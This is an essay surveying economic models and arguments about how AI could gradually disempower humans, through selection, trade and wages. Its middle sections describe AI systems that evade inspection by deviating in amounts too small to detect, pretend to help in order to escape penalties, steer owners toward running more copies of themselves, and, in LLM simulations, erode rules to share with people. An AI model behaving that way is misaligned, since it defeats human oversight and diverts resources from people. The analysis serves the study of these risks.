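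Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy now mostly serves people because people do most of the work and most of the buying. As AI takes over the work, less money reaches people, and as it takes over decisions about suppliers and investments, people direct less of the money that still reaches them. Their argument doesn't require any AI to want more production for its own sake, or any group of AIs to plan a takeover.

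In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but make up a smaller share of the economy. If household spending doubled from 70 to 140 while the economy grew from 100 to 10,000, people would live better, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 1.4%. Most firms would earn more by selling to machines.

In "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford necessities. AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains that serve only people shrink. An insulin factory, for example, has only human customers. If its energy and land become more expensive and its customers have little money, its owner can make more by closing it and selling the site for a data centre. Kulveit and colleagues add that some things might stay cheap even then, such as entertainment, because the thinking needed to produce it would cost so little.

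The second outcome doesn't necessarily follow from the first. A person whose income doubles is worse off only if the price of what she needs more than doubles. That depends on how much land and energy the machines demand and how much of both people own.

### Owners and final buyers

The critics' best reply is that somebody owns these companies, a point Alexander made himself in *Ascended Economy?*. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next could sell to those companies, and so on, but every chain should end in something a person wants. Likewise, if one company owns another, which owns another, somewhere there must be a human who put up the money. Alexander called people the "stockholders of last resort". Nobody would pay to set up a loop of steel and robots that served no one, so such a loop could arise only by accident.

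He still worries about accidents. In a chain of a hundred companies, each might serve the next slightly wrongly, and the last might do something no person would want. He mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. This case is reassuring, since a buyer would have had to agree to the price.

The economist Bob Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, thought Alexander had overlooked the simpler point that steel comes from iron ore and people own the mines. The robots can't multiply without the owners' permission. In the two-company example, the companies have 20 tonnes of steel a round to share between them, so they go out of business if the mine's owner charges 25 tonnes for the ore but survive if she charges 15. Her ownership of the mine then creates human demand, because she wants to trade the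 steel for a house and a holiday, which somebody has to provide.

A reader asked Murphy what would stop the robots from buying the mines with money they could earn honestly, by being very good at providing whatever the owners wanted. Murphy replied that an owner who freed his robots to explore the solar system would be acting on his own preferences. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question. Robots that buy ore have to pay the mine's owner every year, but they would pay for the mine itself only once, so after the last mine was sold they would owe people nothing. Each owner might be right to accept an excellent price, even though none of them would have chosen that result. Murphy's argument therefore holds only as long as people keep the mines, and the market gives them no particular reason to do so.

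Owning shares also differs somewhat from owning a mine. In Critch's story, the automated companies have human boards, but the directors can't work out whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Alexander points out that a company told to maximise shareholder value has not been told to keep its shareholders alive. It might not need human shareholders if other automated companies would buy the shares.

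Another version of the reply is that final spending has to come from someone. That is true, and the paperclip AI can do that spending. A company that buys steel to make car doors is an intermediate buyer, because it wants the steel only for what it can sell later. An AI that buys steel because it wants paperclips is a final buyer, like a person who buys lunch, so it needs no further customer to justify the purchase.

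Alexander considered an agent like this, an automated charity that a rich philanthropist sets up to support mathematics. He wasn't alarmed, because such an agent would have only as much influence as its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%, and people would have the rest. But if the charity earned 10% a year and reinvested everything, while everyone else's wealth grew by 3%, its share would grow from 0.1% to half of all wealth in about 105 years. A paperclip maker could reinvest more than people, who spend much of what they earn on living, because it can put off making paperclips for as long as investing pays better.

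That calculation assumes the AI can keep what it earns. If a human owner takes out the profits every year, the paperclip fund never grows, however clever the AI is. The paper by O'Neill and colleagues is mainly about the danger of developing AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, and it proposes caps on resource use, among other policies. Unlike a shortage of customers, which stops only a company that needs them, an enforced cap on energy would apply to every buyer, including an AI buying for itself.

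## Whether competition removes AI systems that waste resources

A profitable rival could take the paperclip company's customers, and many people hope that competition will remove badly behaved AI systems in the same way. A system that pursues its own goals costs its owner money, so the owner would switch to a better one, and eventually the wasteful systems would be gone.

Competition is less effective at removing wasteful AI systems if those systems influence their owners' decisions about what to run next. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to design data centres. Both do the job, but the second tends to produce designs that need slightly more copies of itself to run. The extra cost is too small for anyone to notice, so the company runs more of the second system each year, even if it is no more useful than the first.

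This is natural selection, which doesn't require living things. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a scientific paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can evolve, and points out that evolution needs neither DNA nor cells.

Selection can also use up resources when nobody wants that outcome. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, applies this idea to colonists spreading between the stars. Whatever the colonists want, those at the frontier will mostly descend from the ones who put the most into spreading quickly. Suppose one group spends half of each planet's resources on new ships and lives on the rest, while another spends everything on ships. If the first group founds two colonies from each planet and the second founds four, then after ten rounds the first has 1,024 new colonies and the second has about a million. Both groups might have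 preferred a galaxy with resources left to live on, but a group that holds back doesn't save those resources, because the other group gets there and uses them.

### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models how this kind of selection affects a competitive market. In the model, machines use electricity to produce goods for people and new machines. Each machine lasts one round, so the economy has to keep replacing them. The software in each machine controls how its output is divided. It first makes a set number of new machines, copying itself onto each one, and then turns the rest of the output into goods. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

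The supply of electricity is fixed, so each machine gets less as the number of machines grows. Suppose that H machines together produce 400H ÷ (100 + H) units of output, and that a new machine takes one unit.

| Machines running | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines, each making one copy of itself and one unit of goods. Selling that unit brings in just enough to pay for the electricity.

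Suppose a programming error leaves a few machines with software that makes two copies of the machine. If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to buy machines that carry it. A firm that ran one would get two worthless machines and no goods, so it couldn't cover its electricity bill and would leave the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that with fully transparent software, the best outcome for people can be a stable equilibrium. This requires buyers to price machines according to their software. If every machine sold for the same price, firms would have no reason to prefer making goods to making machines, and the faulty software would spread even though everyone could read it.

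If buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty machines then double in each round while the normal ones only replace themselves. Starting from one machine in a million, the faulty ones would make up about half of the total after twenty rounds. As the number of machines grows, each gets less electricity, until it can only just replace itself. At that point, shown in the last row of the table, total output is 50% higher than at the start, but people get none of it.

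People still own all the electricity at that point, but its price has fallen to zero because a firm whose machine produces only its own replacement has nothing to pay with. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The only condition of the theorem that fails here is that buyers know what they are buying.

The fixed supply of electricity in this model works like a cap on energy use. It limits how much the whole economy can use but not how the machines divide the output, so it doesn't protect people. Limiting the number of machines wouldn't be enough either. If firms scrapped the surplus machines at random, software that made two copies would still have more surviving copies than software that made one.

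### Why better inspection may not be enough

Real buyers would be somewhere between these extremes. They couldn't predict exactly what a machine's software would do, but they could look at what it had done. In the main version of the model, buyers see how many new machines each machine has made, with some random error. Ely and Szentes prove that however small this error is, the only stable equilibrium is the one where people get nothing.

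This is because small deviations are much harder to catch than large ones. Suppose a reading is never off by more than 0.1, and larger errors are steadily rarer up to that limit. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading is always between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers scrap every copy from any machine with a reading above 1.1, which is the strictest rule that never punishes a normal machine.

| Extra copies per machine | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Surviving copies per machine, on average |
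|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.00495 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

A machine that makes 0.05 extra copies loses more copies to inspection than it gains, so its software dies out, but a machine that makes 0.01 extra copies gains more than it loses. The gain is proportional to the deviation, while the chance of getting caught is proportional to the square of the deviation. Halving the deviation therefore halves the gain but cuts the risk to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gains more copies than it loses.

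A machine that makes h copies leaves at least h × G(1 + a − h) copies that buyers treat as normal, where a is the largest possible error and G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. This lower bound equals 1 for a normal machine, which has h = 1. As h rises above 1, the bound initially increases at the rate 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of errors at a. Ely and Szentes assume that this density is continuous, so it must be zero at a. The initial rate is therefore 1, and some machine with h slightly above 1 always spreads.

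The theorem describes where the economy can settle but doesn't say how long that takes. With the numbers in the table, software that makes 0.01 extra copies would need about 2,800 rounds to grow from one machine in a million to half of them. If inspection were ten times as accurate, the most successful deviation would make only 0.0001 extra copies and would need about 276,000 rounds. If a round took an hour, the growth would take 32 years instead of four months. Better inspection may not stop the process in this model, but it makes it much slower.

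The proof also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 in either direction were equally likely, a machine that made 0.01 extra copies would have a 5% chance of a reading above 1.1, and would leave only about 0.96 surviving copies on average. Inspection whose errors have a sharp limit could therefore keep out small deviations as well as large ones. It is hard to say how common such inspection would be, since most measurement errors tail off gradually.

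Buyers in the model also pay as much for a machine with a reading of 1.09 as for one with a reading of 1.00. A more suspicious buyer could pay a little less for every higher reading, which would make the penalty a first-order effect. But as long as faulty machines are rare, nearly every machine with a high reading is normal. A less suspicious competitor could earn more by buying these machines at a discount, so competition discourages the caution that would protect people.

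### Who makes the copies

The assumption I would expect a software engineer to question first is that each machine copies its own software onto the machines it builds.

A company usually installs software from a master copy. If it checked the master copy and loaded every new machine from it, a machine that built too many others would waste some output, but the new machines would not inherit its fault, so selection could not act on it.

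In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a related criticism of a different argument, that evolution will give AI systems instincts for self-preservation, dominance and accumulating resources. They argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, so the fact that AI systems vary and compete isn't enough to show that they will develop these instincts. Ely and Szentes's argument doesn't depend on machines having such instincts, but it does depend on copying being highly Darwinian, with each machine faithfully passing its faults to the machines it builds.

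A master copy protects people only while they control what goes into it. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of machines producing machines. If one system writes the training data for the next, or grades its answers, some of its tendencies might pass to the new system even though nobody copied its software.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which AI systems sometimes break down and people help decide which ones are restored. AI systems in the same family often share a trained model and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit every copy at once. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends everything it earns on making more copies or gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people. After a shared failure,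 people try to restore the copies that helped them.

Suppose a copy normally leaves two copies in the next cycle, or 1.8 if it helps people. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no others. Over twenty cycles with one failure, three families that each start with a single unit of computing would do very differently:

- If no copies help, the family doubles in every normal cycle, but the failure wipes it out.
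- If all the copies help, the family grows to about 71,000 units.
- If half the copies help, the family grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal cycles, loses half its copies in the failure, and ends with about 99,000 units.

Helping people uses a few resources in every normal cycle and brings a benefit when something goes wrong. Selection can favour this behaviour even if no AI in the family cares about people or expects a failure.

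The amount of help that selection favours depends on four numbers. A failure happens in each cycle with probability p, and helping costs a fraction c of a copy's earnings. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Finally, k is the family's ability to restore its own copies, as a fraction of what people can do. If people provide nothing except restoration, the share of copies that help is

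p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1),

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake, and the third for copies that the family can restore without people. The table shows the result when a failure happens in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of earnings.

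| How often people judge correctly | Family can't restore itself | Restores 10% as much as people | Restores 20% as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% help | 10% help | 0.4% help |
| 95% | 15% help | 4% help | none help |
| 90% | 8% help | none help | none help |
| 85% | none help | none help | none help |

With these numbers, people have to judge correctly more than about 85.5% of the time, even if the AI can't restore itself at all. The general threshold is ((1 − p)c + p) ÷ ((1 − p)c + 2p). Once the AI can restore about 20% as much as people can, or p ÷ ((1 − p)c) in general, even perfect judgement isn't enough. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of their inputs.

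People can do much better by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times, which is closer to what a market does. If they judge copies correctly 90% of the time and helping costs 10% of earnings, a reward worth 12.5% of earnings covers the cost. Selection then favours families in which every copy helps. In this model, it is therefore reasonable to hope that buyers will drop self-serving AI systems, even when buyers make quite a few mistakes.

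Without such rewards, the incentive to help can disappear in three ways. First, the AI might invest in its own backups. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, a copy that gives up 10% of its earnings to help gains 90% of the restoration that people provide, a return of nine to one. Once backups offer a better return, selection favours families that stop helping. Second, the AI population might outgrow people's capacity to restore it. Third, people might stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit.

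The helpful copies may also be too few to sustain the human population. If each helpful copy does as much good as an unhelpful copy does harm, and these effects keep growing as AI becomes more abundant, more than half of the copies would have to help for humans to survive in the long run. The largest share of helpful copies that selection favours in the table is 20%.

People have better protection if the AI can't restore itself at all. Lo and Zhao assume that a smaller human population can restore less of the AI, and that the AI's effect on human population growth has an upper limit. If AI activity then causes the human population to shrink, each failure destroys more of the AI, the harm decreases, and the human population doesn't fall towards zero. In one simulation, 20% of copies helped when 32% were needed. The human population shrank, the AI population collapsed, and people recovered.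 This protection is limited because the theorem sets no minimum on how small the human population may temporarily become.

If the AI can restore itself to some extent, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at different times. In 52% of them, it took at most ten human generations for the share of helpful copies to rise above the level people needed. Early failures helped people by holding back the AI population while the human population, and with it people's capacity to restore AI, was still growing.

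Harsher punishment for unhelpful systems isn't always better. Lo and Zhao work through a case where people misjudge 10% of systems. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and pretending to help reduces it by 15%. A penalty of less than about 12% of a system's growth is too small to make helping worthwhile. A penalty above about 56% favours pretending, because helpful systems sometimes receive it by mistake while successful pretenders never do.

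### Why the two models disagree

In one model, any error at all eventually leaves people with nothing, while in the other, people can make mistakes fairly often and still get useful AI. The models' assumptions differ in three main ways.

| | Ely and Szentes | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls copying | Machines copy their own software; people control the electricity | AI systems finance their own copies; people can restore or reward them |
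| What people observe | How many machines a machine has made, with some error | Whether a copy helped, with a fixed chance of a mistake |
| How large deviations are | As small as necessary to avoid detection | A copy either helps or doesn't |

The models disagree mostly because they allow deviations of different sizes. In Lo and Zhao's model, people have the same chance of noticing each copy that stops helping. If 1% more of a family's copies stop helping, the family saves a little and loses a little restoration, both in proportion to the change, so people only need to be accurate enough for the loss to exceed the saving. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine can deviate by so little that buyers almost never notice.

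Lo and Zhao's result would probably be much more fragile if a copy could cut its service by 1% and still pass as fully helpful nearly every time. Selection might then favour one small cut after another. Market feedback should therefore be better at removing AI systems that fail or cheat outright than at removing those that waste an amount too small to measure. A buyer could partly make up for this by comparing each system with a fixed standard, such as a trusted old version, because comparing it only with current competitors would miss a decline they all shared.

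### When the buyers are also AI systems

Both models give people some power over which systems spread. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) instead supposes that people set the AI systems' initial rules and then have no further control. AI farmers grow barley or hops and have to trade with each other to make beer. Each farm sends some of its beer to people and uses the rest to expand, so generous farms grow more slowly. New farms inherit the rules of the farm that acquired them.

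The farms can read each other's rules before they trade, which lets generous farms boycott selfish ones. But this boycott tends to break down. Nobody punishes a lenient farm, one that sends beer to people but trades with everyone, and it may find more trading partners. Once lenient farms are common, selfish farms can find partners too. A further rule against trading with lenient farms has the same problem, because nobody punishes farms that ignore it. Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules is enough. A rule that refers to itself does work against a few deviant farms. Under it, each farm boycotts any farm whose rules, including this one, are weaker than its own.

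Even that rule fails if deviations keep appearing in a small population. If the generous farms give away half their beer, selfish farms grow faster once they exceed a third of the total. It therefore takes fewer chance deviations to turn a generous population selfish than to turn a selfish one generous. In Chassang's solution, farms are generous and strict only when most other farms have the same rules, and behave selfishly when they are outnumbered. In a simple version with two types of farm, the population spends at least half its time close to fully generous if deviations are rare.

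Chassang also tested these ideas in simulations where an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, made all the farms' decisions. He ran ten simulations for each set of starting rules, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. All the farms started with a rule to give people at least half their beer, but those in the fourth group could give less to a partner who didn't share.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Successful trades |
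|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and boycott selfish farms | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also boycott lenient farms | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax the boycott when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The boycotts helped, but they also prevented trades that would have produced beer. Sharing declined under all four sets of rules, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last twenty rounds. The farms usually weakened the rule about people, added conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes about which seeds grew best, rather than dropping it outright. The speed of the decline is weak evidence about real AI systems, because Chassang replaced 40% of the farms in each round and rewrote rules often to keep the simulations short.

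A boycott also requires AI systems to depend on each other. As Chassang acknowledges, it can't work if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated operations, since a company that grows its own barley and hops can make beer even if other farms refuse to sell to it. The farms must also be able to verify which rules the others actually follow, which is much harder than reading a published document.

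Chassang sees an early form of this kind of selection in the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. The agents' ideas spread, though nothing in the reports suggests that the agents made full copies of themselves. One agent left its findings on the shared message board, along with a mistaken theory about how the evaluation scored its task. A later agent accepted the theory and then organised hundreds of others. Loading every agent from a carefully checked master copy would not have prevented this, because the mistake was on the message board, not in the software.

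## Whether humans could still earn a living by trade

Competition could remove every wasteful AI system and still leave people poor, because the surviving efficient systems would be better workers than people. Many economists reply that people who are worse at everything can still trade. They rely on a result that David Ricardo published in 1817.

### Ricardo's law

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it can make it at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if it is worse at making everything. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties who trade freely can both do at least as well as they would without trade, and both can do better if their opportunity costs differ.

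Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while a person can make one unit of either. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 10 A for every B it makes, while the person gives up only 1 A, so the person has a comparative advantage in B. If they trade one B for 6 A, the person gets 6 A for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI gives up 6 A for a B instead of 10.

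Any price between 1 and 10 A would leave both of them better off, and the law does not determine which price they will agree on. But the person can't earn more than 10 A an hour, because above that price the AI would make its own B. The law does not guarantee that anyone can live on 10 A. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that, across the whole labour market, comparative advantage means some human work keeps some value, but it does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

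Ricardo's law also compares trade only with the two parties leaving each other alone. Suppose the AI could make 50 A with the energy and land that keep the person alive for an hour. The AI would pay up to 50 A for them, and a person who lives by work can pay at most 10 A, so the AI outbids the person. This is consistent with the law, which assumes that the person is there to trade.

An hour of the person's work saves the AI 36 seconds, but the energy and land the person uses in that hour could run the AI for three minutes. If the AI became ten times better at making A and no better at making B, it would trade up to 100 A for a B, so the person could earn ten times as much A. But three minutes of AI time would then produce 500 A, so the AI would still outbid the person for the energy and land by five to one.

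### Scarce computing

The person in this example loses because running more AI takes only energy and land. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks computing power will be scarcer than this assumes. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will still have well-paid jobs. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend on deals. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also argues that people will stay in work because they are short of time, while AI is short of computing power.

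In Smith's main example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing to produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

Readers told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of its best uses would rise without limit. But more computing can increase total wealth even as each additional unit adds less. Suppose there is so much computing that its next best use is worth only $900. An AI appointment then costs $900 and is worth $1,000, which leaves the patient $100 better off. To match that, the human doctor can charge at most $100 for her appointment, which is worth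 $200. If the next best use is worth only $800, she can't charge anything.

Computing is scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of research on AI trends, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. That is roughly 1% to 5% of the number of workers worldwide, although the same chips could run billions of copies of more efficient open models. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that decline came entirely from needing less computing, then within two years, even by the lower estimate, the same chips could run more copies of a model as capable as today's frontier model than there are workers. Those copies couldn't do every human job, but the scarcity that Smith relies on may not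 last.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which people need as much as AI does. If using more energy were enough to create more computing, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He gives two cases in which markets sent local resources to rich people far away. Farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

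He doubts that AI will reach this point, because turning energy into computing is so difficult. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while energy prices have hardly changed, so something other than energy must be holding computing back. This is good evidence of a bottleneck today, but a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing.

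Smith also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy. He called for laws to limit data centres' use of both, which would protect people from the market.

### Horses

Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligence would not give people sunlight for nothing, also doubts that they could buy it. Bernard Arnault would pay someone $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could nearly always make things itself with fewer resources than it would have to trade for them. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight.

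He says Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing, and he gives horses as a counterexample. Suppose a horse does $10 of haulage a day and costs $8 to keep. Lorries then reduce the value of that work to $3. The horse is as strong as before, and may still have a comparative advantage in some kinds of haulage, but its owner now loses $5 a day by keeping it.

Smith finds the comparison worrying too, but he notes that feed became cheaper, while land for stables in cities and the time people spent looking after horses became too expensive. A horse's owner also decided whether it was worth keeping, whereas people can own land, vote and change the law. These differences are important, but none of them makes a person's work worth more. The ability to learn a new trade, which a horse lacks, might do so, but only while there are trades in which AI is not much better and cheaper.

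### Slow and unreliable partners

Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replied to Smith that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI. A likely example is the assumption that dealing with a trading partner costs nothing.

In the worked example, an hour of human work saves the AI 36 seconds. If the AI had to spend 40 seconds explaining the job, waiting for answers and checking the result, it would be better off making the B itself, even if the person worked for free. A mistake that damages something else would make the trade even worse.

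Longer jobs reduce this problem. If the AI needs five minutes to train someone who then works unsupervised, it recovers that time after a little over eight hours. It could also leave any supervision to a cheaper AI or to another person. The costs of dealing with people would therefore rule out small, closely supervised tasks before they ruled out whole jobs.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, conclude that powerful AI agents and much weaker humans would not trade at all. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents. Each agent permanently sets what share of its money to spend on its own products and on those of each other agent. It chooses the shares that maximize its long-run average benefit, so it has to consider how much of its money will come back.

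Two agents will trade only if each gets at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own. For example, suppose there is one dollar in total, and the other agent spends everything it has with you. A dollar gives you a benefit of 1 if you spend it on your own products and 1.5 if you spend it on theirs. If you always buy from them, each of you holds half the money on average, so you get 0.75 a round. If you buy only from yourself, you end up with all the money and get 1 a round.

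Cai and colleagues' result about superintelligence concerns two powerful agents and two weak ones. They assume that any buyer gets more for a dollar from either powerful agent than from either weak one. The powerful agents therefore never buy from the weak ones, and a weak agent that bought from the powerful ones would eventually run out of money.

This result is much less general than the paper's title suggests, because its main assumption excludes the case that Ricardo described. In the worked example, the AI could make only 0.6 B in the time it takes to make 6 A, but it can buy a whole B from the person for 6 A. A weak seller can win customers by charging less, but nobody in this model can cut a price, because the benefit of a dollar spent with each seller is fixed in advance. The model also doesn't represent different kinds of goods, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. When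 trade with the powerful agents stops, the weak agents keep trading with each other instead of starving, because the model contains no land or energy for the powerful agents to buy. Still, the paper illustrates the real problem that people who buy from AI and sell it nothing will eventually run out of money.

### The price of an hour of AI work

The most that people can earn in competition with AI depends on what an hour of AI work costs. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why economists disagree about this price in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any work a person can do. Byrnes treats it as a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots, and shows that three familiar principles can't all be true of it:

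- When the number of workers grows, people find new and productive things for them to do, so labour stays valuable. This implies that the package will be expensive.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply. This implies that the package will be cheap.
- The world economy can't keep growing by much more than 100% a year.

AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product. If AGI and the hardware it needs are expensive, people can make a fortune by building more chips and robots, and if they are cheap, people can make a fortune by using them to start new businesses. Supply and demand therefore both keep growing, and anyone who accepts the first two principles has to reject the third.

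Explosive growth could raise or lower wages. If new uses for AI appear faster than new chips, an hour of AI work stays expensive and people who compete with it can charge more. If the chips come faster, wages fall. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run at today's prices, and nobody competing directly with it at that price could earn enough to eat. He also expects the race between new uses and new chips to continue until solar cells and factories cover the Earth's surface, by which time land would be very scarce.

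One reader objected that the first two principles measure prices differently. A chip's price might be high compared with the income it can generate and low compared with the whole economy, so both principles could hold. For a worker, the important measure is how much food and housing an hour's pay will buy, and the reader doubted that general principles could predict this.

Even if an economy always creates new work, that work might not go to people. As another reader pointed out, if there were 100 AIs for every person, unemployment among AIs and people combined could be only 1% with every human out of work.

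People might still prefer to hire other people for some things, just as they still watch humans play chess, although computers play it better, and keep horses for pleasure. Byrnes agrees that such jobs could survive, but only if the customers have money. If people could sell their services only to one another while buying everything else from AI, their combined wealth would shrink towards zero, so at least some would need another source of income.

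### Wages when machines can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how wages change on the way to full automation. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one is little use without more of the rest.

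The table applies their formula to an economy with ten times as much capital (machines and equipment) as labour, where the tasks depend strongly on each other. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises wages because machines do their share of the work cheaply and the tasks that only people can do limit output. Later, too few of these tasks remain to keep workers scarce. Wages fall by about 85% from their peak, and most of the fall happens while output is still rising. A long period of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that they will keep rising.

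In the long run, wages depend on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit. If it does, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If it doesn't, and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

In the table, wages collapse only to their level without machines, because the model treats a unit of labour and a unit of capital as equally productive at any task both can do. Korinek and Suh find that wages are lower if the economy also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals.

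*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing can replace any worker, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. In the worked example, an hour of the person's work replaces 36 seconds of AI time, worth 10 A. Restrepo explains that a trading partner as large as the AI economy makes both goods itself, so its own costs set the price and the person earns the full 10 A. But the AI could make what it buys for the same 10 A, so it would lose nothing by ending the trade.

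Restrepo expects AI to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and running logistics. People might keep some other work, such as hospitality and live performance, but it would pay less than the cost of replacing them with computing.

The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. If eight billion people each earned the value of their brain's computing, together they would receive less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all income.

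Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, the market would not be using their labour efficiently. In his main model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant, and wages stop rising too. This contradicts Smith's claim that the value of computing would increase without limit. But when AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep growing, because each unit of computing produces ever more.

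The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. As Restrepo says, if production also needs land or energy, the zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for them. The person who could pay 10 A for land worth 50 A to the AI would have nowhere to set up the zone. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

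Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, is more pessimistic because he expects some essential resources to stay scarce. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land, and AGI counts as extra labour. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land:

output = technology × labour<sup>0.6</sup> × capital<sup>0.3</sup> × land<sup>0.1</sup>

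The wage is what one more worker would add to output. If AGI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 94%. Barnett worries about this in the short term, because AI systems might multiply much faster than capital such as railways and factories. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by only half, and technology that doubled productivity would make up for that. He therefore thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

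He doesn't expect technology to keep up for ever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, every further increase in AI labour and capital pushes wages down, because the supply of land and energy doesn't grow with them.

In an economy where only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence indefinitely, because some workers would die, making labour scarcer and pushing wages back up. AGI removes this floor because it can replace the missing workers, so wages could fall to the cost of the energy needed to run an AI that does the same job. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though these are guesses rather than results from the formula.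 He does not predict that people will starve, because they might have other income. In *Life after work*, written for the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) even expect living standards to rise sharply while wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments.

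## Whether humans could live on what they own

A person with enough property doesn't need a wage, which is partly why Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil can expect living standards to rise while wages collapse. If the AI obeys the law and pays for everything it uses, its spending becomes income for whoever owns what it buys.

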